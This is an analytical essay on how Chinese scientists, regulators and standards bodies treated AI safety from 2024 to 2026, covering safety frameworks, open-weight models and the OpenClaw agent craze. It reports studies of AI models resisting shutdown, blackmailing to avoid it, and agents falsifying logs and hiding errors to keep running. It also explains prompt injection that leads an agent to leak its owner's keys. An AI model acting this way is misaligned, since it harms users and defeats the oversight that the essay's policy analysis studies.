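Yao was probably the most influential of the scientists who spoke up. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and returned to China in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua after thirty years at American universities. He created a highly selective programme there, and its graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. Sheehan traces Yao's public references to AI safety back to about 2020 and says they became more frequent and urgent in 2023. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety. Zhou Bowen, the new director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, made the same argument.

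Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, ran Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research. He compared AI to nuclear technology and said that, if humankind had a choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. He evidently didn't think there was such a choice, and he went on working with industry. Xue worked on the subject through the science ministry's committee and the dialogues. In 2024 all three men co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others. The paper, published in *Science*, warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". Tsinghua published the whole article in Chinese.

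Gao Wen was less worried about the timing and described AGI as a distant possibility at the same conference in July 2024, although he had co-written a paper that called an uncontrolled intelligence explosion catastrophic. The two positions are compatible, but timing affects priorities. A danger decades away justifies some research now, whereas one that may be close could justify limits on what companies build.

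Others objected that the greater danger was falling behind. According to Sheehan, scholars and policy advisers often repeated a Party slogan that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Even someone who fully accepts the case for extreme risk can use this slogan to argue against acting on it. Sheehan also mentions a complaint in AI policy circles around the world that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms such as bias. Zhang Bo had expressed a similar view in 2022, when he worried more about bias and fraud than about a takeover.

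Doubters are probably under-represented in English accounts of these years. Wasil and Durgin say they searched for statements acknowledging extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks were. MIRI likewise set out to collect promising signals. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) used a broader sample, questioning 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Students who agreed could still fear a disaster, but the alarm of a few eminent professors was not the general mood on their campuses.

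### The Third Plenum

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for roughly the next five years. In its decision, the leadership promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English version, but did not explain which dangers it meant. The Chinese word translated as "safety" is again *anquan*.

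Sheehan concludes from the clause's placement that the leadership was thinking of large-scale threats to public safety rather than censorship. The clause is in a part of the national security section about protecting the public, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and just after a line on cybersecurity. A separate section covers content from generative AI.

The passage's placement is persuasive evidence of how large a harm the leadership had in mind, but not of how that harm would come about. The passage could refer to a terrorist following a chatbot's instructions, a faulty system in a power station or a model that resists shutdown. The Party's own commentaries did not settle the matter. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, much the same worries as in the 2017 plan. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's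 main newspaper, came closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for "frontier safety technology" and for large models that are safe and controllable.

That August, Sheehan argued more broadly that concern about extreme risk had begun among elite scientists and was gaining ground with policymakers. He considered this plausible partly because Chinese academics sit on government advisory bodies and have more say in policy than their American counterparts, while business leaders have less. But he cautioned that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and that the government had not announced a safety institute like those in Britain and America.

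The evidence supports his claim about the scientists, who had signed detailed warnings. The evidence about the leadership consists of a few clauses, most of which could also refer to something more ordinary.

### The first safety framework

TC260 gave more detail on 9 September 2024, when it released the first edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) at China's cybersecurity week in Guangzhou, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The framework divides 26 risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased data, and those that arise from its use, such as fraud. The last is the risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", in which a system could acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

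TC260's own English version states that there "is a risk" of AI becoming self-aware, copying itself and gathering resources. The Chinese is more tentative. The China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates it as a possibility that "is not ruled out", and calls the scenario a "final flourish" on a list of mostly familiar dangers. The scenario appears under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. Self-awareness is an odd item to include, because a program doesn't need it to copy itself or gather resources.

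A closing table matches each risk to countermeasures. Its only technical measure for uncontrollable AI is to equip systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, with efficient emergency controls. The table lists the same measure for the risk that AI will upset the traditional social order. Emergency controls would help if an AI system running part of a power grid malfunctioned, but they would be much less useful against the system in the scenario, which has copied itself and found resources elsewhere, perhaps on computers outside those sectors.

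Discussion of the misuse of AI for weapons was more practical. Developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of training, remove features that people might abuse and trace who ends up using their systems. These measures are also incomplete, but they give developers specific tasks.

Some of the general advice could also help with loss of control. TC260 wanted the authorities to register systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, though it did not specify the level. It advised users in key sectors to keep AI under human authority and be able to return quickly to manual methods. It told developers to test models in isolated environments and find "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep "value and ethical risks" under control. This made alignment an official instruction to developers, but the sentence was about bias and training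 data and did not mention systems that seek power. TC260 also proposed no tests for self-copying or power-seeking, although Chinese researchers were already working on ways to evaluate power-seeking.

The framework was not binding, and the China Media Project called it a roadmap, "or even a wishlist". The project also noted that the CAC had required digital watermarks on AI-generated video since 2022, but companies often ignored the rule, and some removed the marks for paying subscribers. If regulators were not enforcing a simple labelling rule, a voluntary paragraph about AI seizing power was unlikely to change developers' behaviour soon.

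The drafters were hardly worried about open models. They noted that flaws in one model can pass to others built on it, but otherwise they treated open source as a way to cope if foreign governments cut off chips, software and tools. They said China should make AI technologies available on open-source terms and encourage joint development of alternatives. They did not discuss what someone might do with a powerful model after downloading it and removing its safeguards.

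## 2025: DeepSeek's success and the first official warning about open models

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a young company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone could download R1's weights, and it was about as good at mathematics and programming as the best reasoning model OpenAI then offered. DeepSeek also published several smaller models trained on R1's answers, the smallest of which could run on a laptop.

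In 2025 Western investors sold technology shares because of a Chinese model, two years after Chinese commentators had been asking why ChatGPT had not come from China. Within weeks DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). The leadership mostly concluded that Chinese AI was now good enough to use everywhere, though having nearly caught up could in principle have allowed China to be more cautious.

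But R1 also meant that dangerous capabilities could now appear first in a Chinese laboratory, as Singer and colleagues point out. They add that Chinese leaders may worry more about those capabilities than about American products, which China's internet controls largely keep out.

### Accelerator and brakes

The day after R1's release, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He warned that disorderly AI competition between countries could become a "grey rhino", a large and obvious danger that people fail to act on. He also said that drivers need to be sure of their brakes before they can accelerate with confidence. Given the timing, he was very unlikely to be responding to DeepSeek. His comparison expresses Xi's formula on development and security more vividly, but is no clearer about when to slow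 development.

In April the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems. This went further than the Third Plenum's promise of "oversight systems" nine months earlier because it named specific systems that an agency could build, though it did not specify which risks they should address.

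The plans for adoption were much more specific. In August the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumption, public services and government. The opinions call for the adoption rate of "new-generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council did not define the rate, so it is unclear whether officials will count people, companies or devices, and a person whose new phone has a built-in assistant might count as an adopter. The targets do not mean that AI will do 70% of the country's work or account for 70% of its economy.

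The State Council set no such target for safety. According to *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), the opinions call for better *anquan* capabilities and "dynamic and agile" governance. Officials judged by results therefore had a numerical target for adoption but only a general aspiration for safety. The adoption target also covers AI agents, which can do more damage than chatbots when they go wrong because they act on their own.

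### The association and the argument in Paris

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and by mid-2024 several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival bodies. Singer and colleagues think the government avoided choosing between them by making CnAISDA a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and research institutes under the industry ministry.

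The association resembles its British counterpart mainly in name. The British institute started with £50 million a year, employs more than 100 people and tests advanced models itself. By mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, although some of its members test models. Its website was only in English, which is odd for a body that hopes to influence Chinese developers. Its English name puts safety before development, an order the Chinese name reverses. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably supported the association mostly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, though they believe the scientists' own concern is genuine.

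Fu Ying presented the association in Paris and in an article for the South China Morning Post. She ended the article by defending open models against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing the weights of ever more powerful systems could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency also makes problems easier to find, so they are safer overall than the closed systems of the leading Western companies. The two debated the point on a panel in Paris. The BBC reported that Bengio repeated his concern about criminals misusing open models but conceded that outsiders could more easily find safety problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

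They were partly talking about different dangers. Fu's argument is strongest for accidental faults, which thousands of independent testers are more likely to find than one company's staff. It is weaker for misuse, because criminals can remove a model's safeguards without relying on a fault that somebody could have found and fixed. Even when testers find an accidental fault, it remains in the copies already downloaded. "Transparency" also overstates what outsiders can see. They can test an open model as much as they like, but they cannot tell from its billions of numbers why it behaves as it does.

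Whether the benefits of open inspection outweigh the risk of misuse depends mostly on how much harm a single misuser could do. They probably do if the worst case is a better phishing email, but no amount of inspection would compensate for one amateur making a pathogen with a model's guidance. Fu's case was therefore fairly strong for the models of early 2025, but it weakens as models improve.

The document that the association's founders handed out in Paris is harder to reconcile with her view. It says the international community should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese text refers to means of stopping their distribution (分发). With an open-weight model, this is possible only before release, so somebody would have to decide in advance which models are too dangerous to publish. The document does not say who would decide, and it does not mention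 open models. The English text also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text mentions early warning but not thresholds.

### Shanghai in July

Singer and colleagues suggested that the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July would be an early test of the association's influence. They would look at how seriously top leaders discussed the safety of frontier models and whether concrete commitments followed.

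Li Qiang opened the conference and said that humanity should always control AI, but his message was very similar to the previous year's, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. He also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, whose announced aims were mostly to share the benefits of AI.

The association ran a three-hour session on development and safety, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission confirmed at the session that the association had government support. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

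The association also released a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The number of signatories rose from 17 to 22. The companies now promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess more carefully how people might abuse their systems in high-risk situations. But the text did not define those fields, and the drafters had removed the earlier references to AI agents and robots. Concordia AI found the companies' published accounts of carrying out their promises rather generic.

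Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the most interesting speech. He argued that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training, it would develop faster and could go beyond what people can predict or control. He added that a company or country that deploys AI quickly may gain a temporary advantage, but will probably weaken human oversight and its own understanding of the system. Zheng had not spoken publicly about these risks before, and he was the expert who had briefed the Politburo in April. He may not have told the Politburo the same thing, but its members had chosen an adviser who took recursive self-improvement seriously. His warning about rapid deployment is also in tension with the AI+ targets, which the State Council published the following month.

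Just before the conference, the International Dialogues on AI Safety held their fourth meeting in Shanghai. The signatories, among them Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun, wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. At earlier meetings the participants had described such behaviour mainly as a future risk.

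Open models also came up briefly at the Shanghai conference, which issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. These included an "open source compliance system" and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Concordia AI notes that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that it named no body to carry it out.

### The second safety framework

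TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre released *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* on 15 September 2025, a year after the first edition. The preface describes AI as having advanced "beyond expectation" and gives two examples: powerful reasoning models, and efficient, lightweight open models that make AI much easier to deploy (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, China Daily). DeepSeek had released models of both kinds within a single day that January.

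The new edition was much more practical. Geopolitechs compares the first to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life, such as a way for developers to restore an earlier version of a model. The drafters also added a method of grading risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the five grades, from "low" to "extremely serious", in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help turn the method into a formal standard.

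The drafters explained that models learn basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons because developers train them on very broad collections of text. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model. Extremists could combine this knowledge with the retrieved documents to design, make and use such weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model unavoidably gives it knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

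The main technical remedy, as in 2024, was to keep sensitive data out of training. This is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a developer releases a model's weights, because users cannot extract knowledge the model never acquired. But the drafters' scenario also involved retrieval, which supplies documents after training, so a user with the right papers could give the model the information the developer left out.

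On 27 November the State Council's information office also raised the concern about weapons, writing in an arms control white paper that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, this was probably the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the problem.

The new edition kept the first edition's scenario of an AI that seeks power, but added a cause, a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence, and said this could not be ruled out. If abilities grow gradually, regulators can see a model approaching a dangerous level and move it up the five grades in time, but after a sudden leap they might not learn that a system belonged in the top grade until it had already reached that level.

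The idea has some basis. A World Internet Conference report from later that autumn noted that some abilities appear suddenly, rather than improving steadily, once developers pass a certain amount of computing power or model size. This supports the claim that a new skill can surprise developers. It does not show that a machine would compete with humanity for control, and the drafters did not explain how one would lead to the other.

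TC260 added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. An appendix explaining the principle lists human control first, which means people should set up a control system at critical stages and keep the final decision. It also requires value alignment. For "extreme situations", TC260 proposed circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses some limit, and "one-click control", which lets a person stop it at once.

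Like the emergency controls of 2024, these measures help only if the AI cannot get around them. CAICT later cited an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Open-weight models pose a simpler problem, because whoever downloads one controls whether that copy is shut down.

### What to do about open models

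Sheehan and Singer describe the new edition as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, although TC260 had already noted in 2024 that flaws in one model can pass to others built on it. In 2025 the drafters linked this risk to open models in particular and added a warning about deliberate misuse.

The first danger is that adapted models can inherit hidden defects from the base model. If a base model tends to write code with a particular security hole, the versions that thousands of companies adapt for hospitals, banks and customer service may do the same. The companies often cannot find the defect because they do not know what data the original developer used. CAICT similarly says that a firm building on someone else's model can add filters around it, but that this does not effectively prevent faults inside it.

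The second is that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", because they can retrain a capable system instead of building one. In an academic essay that autumn, Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, warned that models altered in this way could make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

The drafters' technical countermeasure, however, was a single sentence calling for people to strengthen "the assessment of security flaws propagation" from base and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call it unsatisfying. It addresses only the first danger, since a base model could pass every test for hidden defects and still be an excellent starting point for a criminal. The drafters also didn't say who should do the assessment, whether it should come before release, or what result should stop a developer from publishing.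 Geopolitechs also lists open-source and supply-chain security among the broader governance measures, but neither its account nor Sheehan and Singer's describes a limit on what developers may release.

The grading method doesn't fill the gap either, because it depends on what people use a system for and at what scale, and a developer who publishes weights cannot know this in advance.

TC260 had better ideas to draw on. The Peking University survey of alignment had already suggested measuring, before release, how easily someone could retrain a model for harm. Other Chinese researchers were trying to make such retraining fail. A team at South China University of Technology taught a model to answer harmful requests with something harmless and irrelevant, so a question about making a bomb might get instructions for making coffee. If an attacker then trains the model to comply with harmful requests,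 its general ability to follow instructions breaks down, which makes it much less useful. AI Safety in China reports that the method did better than rival methods on several standard tests, though this does not show that it would stop a determined attacker. TC260 could at least have asked developers to try such methods and publish the results.

In November, CAICT published tests of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated nine models as medium risk and two as high risk. The reported results are for models with their existing safeguards, so they probably understate what a criminal could get from a version retrained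 to remove them.

Working code does not guarantee a successful attack, however. In a more realistic test by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others, seven frontier models solved some simple tasks but none got past real cyber defences. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, CAICT warned that KawaiiGPT, a criminal tool already in circulation, could be running in under five minutes, but the newsletter also quotes an outside analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming. At the end of 2025, misuse of open models for hacking was a real but limited danger, and the main reason to act on it was how fast the models were improving.

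Chinese law gave regulators little power over open models. In an article in *Science* that autumn, several legal and industry experts, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that Chinese AI rules focus on companies that provide services and exempt research and the open release of models. The rules therefore mostly do not apply to a firm that only publishes weights. The experts considered this good for innovation, but they also acknowledged possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. Notably, a DeepSeek employee co-wrote this months after the company had benefited so much from openness. The experts did not say where caution should begin, which became the main subject of the 2026 debate over open weights.

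Official support for open source continued. At the World Internet Conference in November, the CAC's chief engineer, Wu Dong, said that China would continue to prioritise AI development from 2026 to 2030, with open-source ecosystems as one focus, according to China Daily. CAICT's industry report *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026) called the open-source ecosystem a key force in making AI widely available. The CAC, which had supervised the first official warning about open models, thus also supported having more of them. The two positions are compatible if only a few models are dangerous, but someone would have to identify those models.

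### How urgent was loss of control?

The experts who explained the framework to Chinese readers emphasised human survival more than the text itself does. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new edition a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because its main aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. He described the bottom line as national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. In his view, this was the first time policy had covered existential dangers such as AI-made weapons of mass destruction or AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

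Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's own website, so it is good evidence of what the regulator was happy for people to read. It is weaker evidence of what the regulator would do, because official explainers usually stress what is new and important about a document. Hong's claim is a little generous, since TC260 had described a power-seeking AI the year before. That scenario came last in a list of ethical risks in 2024, but by 2025 preventing it was one of the principles for the whole framework. Sheehan and Singer add a political reason for the interest in this risk: an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control.

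A week after the framework, TC260 published a guide to AI emergencies, a subject that Xi had raised in April. It covers how companies should classify incidents and when they should suspend a service or notify regulators. Its three categories are harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. According to AI Safety in China, it does not mention loss of control. If a company's AI agent copied itself to another server, the incident would have no obvious category. TC260 was evidently more willing to include loss of control in a statement of principles than in instructions that companies might have to follow.

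CAICT gave the clearest official reasoning for treating the danger as less pressing. In a 58-page report on 24 November, it proposed ranking risks by three things: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China summarises the results:

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risks that existing systems already show | High | High | – | High |
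| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

This order was defensible because regulators had limited staff and knew how to reduce data leaks, while nobody yet knew how to control a superhuman system. CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring of the danger and technical preparation for it.

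The method has weaknesses. Its criteria of likelihood and maturity overlap. The main reason to think that AGI will not escape control soon is that nobody has built it, so the ranking marks the risk down twice for much the same reason. It also leaves out how long preparation takes and whether people could recover afterwards. A permanent loss of control could not be corrected, unlike the fault behind a data leak. CAICT also grouped loss of control with self-awareness, for which it cited a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. This is poor evidence, because computer programs routinely exchange data in forms that people can't read.

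CAICT's next report on AI safety, published in January 2026, made the low estimate of likelihood harder to defend. It listed the "failure of value alignment" and "technical loss of control" among the systemic problems that models bring. It cited o3's resistance to shutdown and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs to avoid being shut down. These experiments used contrived situations and do not show that a takeover was near, but they show behaviour that would matter in a more capable system. The report also said that the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons is difficult to calculate. If so, a ranking that depends on likelihood is less reliable than it looks.

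The World Internet Conference took a graver view. Its AI committee released a report at the conference in Wuzhen on 8 November, under the leadership of Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge (China Daily, 2025). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* describes major risks that could affect strategic security, critical infrastructure and human survival. It calls for countries to share warnings and agree on emergency procedures under the United Nations, including suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of a dangerous model. It looks for precedents in nuclear safety, climate science, trade, public health and transport, and concludes that AI is too different to be governed by a copy of any existing system.

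Their evidence for growing danger was mostly about more ordinary harms. The Chinese edition, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60% of these involved problems such as technical reliability, digital security, privacy and accountability. The increase must also be partly due to more people using AI and reporting on it. It supports the case for better monitoring, but provides little evidence about risks to human survival.

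The two reports disagreed more about timing than severity. CAICT also rated the potential harm as very high. Their purposes differed too. CAICT, which serves the ministry responsible for the industry, was advising on what to do first. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, with about 40 contributors from China and abroad, were arguing for an international system. Because that system would take years to build, there was good reason to start before the danger was close.

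The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, so the report probably reached people who write Chinese AI rules. It seems to have had less effect on their superiors. AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

Some scholars wanted legal powers in place before an emergency. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the drafters of the Model Law, proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily stop the development or deployment of a specific AI technology if it posed an extreme risk. He wanted strict conditions to prevent abuse. The power could also work for open models if the government used it before the developer published the weights. But Zhou admitted that Chinese legal scholars did not agree on the need for a general AI law, and the legislature was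 not treating one as urgent.

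## January–June 2026: AI agents bring the risks to a wider public

Until early 2026, it was mostly scientists, lawyers and standards drafters who argued in China about whether AI might escape control. Then a free program by an Austrian programmer led many other people to give an AI agent broad access to their own computers. Regulators had little ready for this, and DigiChina's *Lexicon* (October 2025) had described Chinese regulation of agents as nascent.

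### Raising lobsters

Peter Steinberger released the program, OpenClaw, in November 2025. It works with a separate AI model, which the user picks from an AI company, and adds instructions for dividing a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software and a memory of earlier work. If a shopkeeper asks it to answer customers' emails every morning, OpenClaw passes the request to the model, which chooses a first step, such as opening the inbox. OpenClaw carries out that step and reports the result, the model chooses the next one, and this repeats until the job is done.

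Chinese users called this "raising a lobster", after the red lobster in the logo. On a Friday in early March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing it. They included students, retirees and office workers, according to *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026).

Many users hoped OpenClaw would be useful or make them money. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker who wanted an agent to organise what he knew about his industry. Others wanted to run a company alone, and Shenzhen's Longgang district offered one-person companies grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million). Businesses also made the program easier to use. Alibaba released a phone version for people who cannot code, and Tencent and ByteDance built OpenClaw functions into their chat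 and office apps, as Caixin (2026) reported. People who still needed help could pay 50 to 300 yuan for remote installation or about 500 yuan for a home visit, according to Cheng's *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products* (2026). Gordon adds that engineers would also charge to remove it.

Many people also rushed to adopt AI agents because they worried that AI would make them obsolete, according to a commentary from state television's website, 央视网 (2026). It found that the satisfied users were mostly programmers, managers and analysts with a lot of repetitive computer work. Most others struggled to install the agents, showed them off and then stopped using them.

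Xinmin (2026) reports that a visitor to a "lobster conference" in Shanghai on 15 March asked an AI agent for a video of people queuing to install "lobsters", meaning AI agents. The agent's owner let it work without checking each step, and it produced a convincing video of people queuing to install actual lobsters. A caption at the end said they were really installing anxiety. The agent's misunderstanding did no harm in this case, but a similar mistake could if an agent were managing a bank account.

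The craze faded fairly quickly. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) found that non-technical users were disappointed because the agent was slow, difficult and expensive. When a much simpler version came out in late August, 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) called OpenClaw a lobster that had almost gone cold.

### The official warnings

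The industry ministry's vulnerability database had issued its first warning on 5 February, a month before the queues. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that on 10 March the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile". To act for its user, the program needs access to files, other software and often passwords, so an intruder who breaks into it gets access to all of these too.

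In a prompt injection attack, an attacker misdirects an agent without breaking in, by hiding an instruction in a web page that the agent reads while doing an ordinary task. The model receives its owner's orders and the page's contents as the same kind of text, so it may obey the hidden instruction and send the owner's keys to the attacker. CNCERT also warned of malicious plugins and of "misoperation", in which the agent misunderstands a request and deletes emails or important business data, according to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026).

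A university's notice to its users, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, added that more than 340,000 copies worldwide were exposed to the public internet. It said that misunderstandings were especially common with small or outdated models. It also warned that customers who use the paid installers may be giving a thief access to their computers.

The state was stricter with its own staff. Government bodies and state companies, including the largest banks, told employees not to install OpenClaw on work computers, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). Some notices only required prior approval. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

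On 17 March the Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual" (安全养殖手册). It warned that someone might take over the computer, steal the user's data or use the agent's social media accounts to spread false information, and that flaws in the program might let attackers get past its restrictions. The ministry advised users to check which permissions they had granted and whether the control panel was visible from the internet, encrypt sensitive data, and distrust unknown plugins.

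The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, told people to welcome the age of AI and turn their OpenClaw "lobsters" into law-abiding, productive "digital employees", even though OpenClaw is a foreign program with full access to users' computers. am730's *OpenClaw爆紅 國安部發布「龍蝦安全養殖手冊」*, which reported the ministry's advice, says many people had already uninstalled the program. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association issued guidance for users, cloud companies and developers. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* reports that they told ordinary users to keep OpenClaw on a separate device or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer isolated from the real one.

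These warnings reached far more people than a standards document would. The phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed one million views on RedNote, a social network popular for lifestyle advice, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times, according to AI Safety in China. The forwards are better evidence of concern, because people counted as viewers may have only scrolled past. Neither figure measures how many people changed their settings.

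### Security faults and loss of control

Most of the officials' warnings concerned ordinary computer security. When an attacker hijacks an agent, a person is still directing it, so the harm is misuse. The usual remedies are to fix the software, restrict access and check where plugins come from, but these may not be enough. In one experiment, attacks that hid malicious code in the helper scripts of plugins for coding agents worked in 95% of attempts across four models. Simply inserting the malicious instructions worked in 11%, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

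Misoperation is closer to misalignment because nobody intends the harm. But an agent that deletes the wrong emails has often just made a mistake, and its owner can usually stop it. Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) discusses a user who tried to stop her agent from her phone and could not. This was a very small loss of control, since turning off a home computer stops any agent running on it. It would have been much more worrying if the agent had taken steps to keep running.

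Chinese researchers were finding such behaviour in tests. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave agents tasks that they could complete only by acting maliciously. Eight of the ten frontier models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some agents that noticed they might be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. Others broke rules out of loyalty to the person they served. Better reasoning made the misbehaviour more open without reducing it, as the models justified breaking the rules instead of deceiving people.

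A team around Yang Min at Fudan University found instead that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing as legitimate work. The two results differ on whether capable agents become more secretive, perhaps because the tests differed, but neither suggests that greater capability alone will solve the problem. The dilemmas in the first study left no honest way to finish the job, so its rates are a poor guide to how often a lobster misbehaves when sorting emails.

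Many Chinese experts still thought that warnings of runaway agents were overstated. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* summarises their argument that such scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can limit its computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. This is convincing for an agent that a competent company runs in its own data centre, but less so for the agents running on people's laptops in March 2026, because owners had often granted them the highest permissions to make them more useful.

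Even so, most lobsters were easy to stop, because they relied on a model that a company supplied over the internet and could cut off. Running an open-weight model at home would remove that safeguard, though most households could not afford the hardware for a really capable one.

### The reaction to Mythos

OpenClaw had shown what could go wrong when Chinese users trusted an agent too much. That spring, officials also worried that Anthropic's Mythos, a powerful American model, might help someone attack China. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, drawing on The New York Times, reports that the model's release caused concern in Beijing. It also mentions new official guidelines and warnings about rogue agents, and a draft cybercrime law that would require companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code.

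The worry was mainly about hacking. The draft law deals with misuse, so it would cover a model that obeyed a criminal but might not cover one with strange goals of its own. Chen Yixin's September essay on American models, which also named OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, had a similar emphasis.

Mythos may have added to the pressure for rules on agents, but there is stronger evidence for other causes. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed safety commitments on agents in early February. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March and listed agents among its priorities on 4 April. AI Safety in China expected OpenClaw to speed up standards already in preparation.

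The government also wanted people to use more agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official presented the rules as a way to carry out the AI+ initiative and meet its adoption targets. The official cited privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) as the reasons for caution.

### What the agent rules ask for

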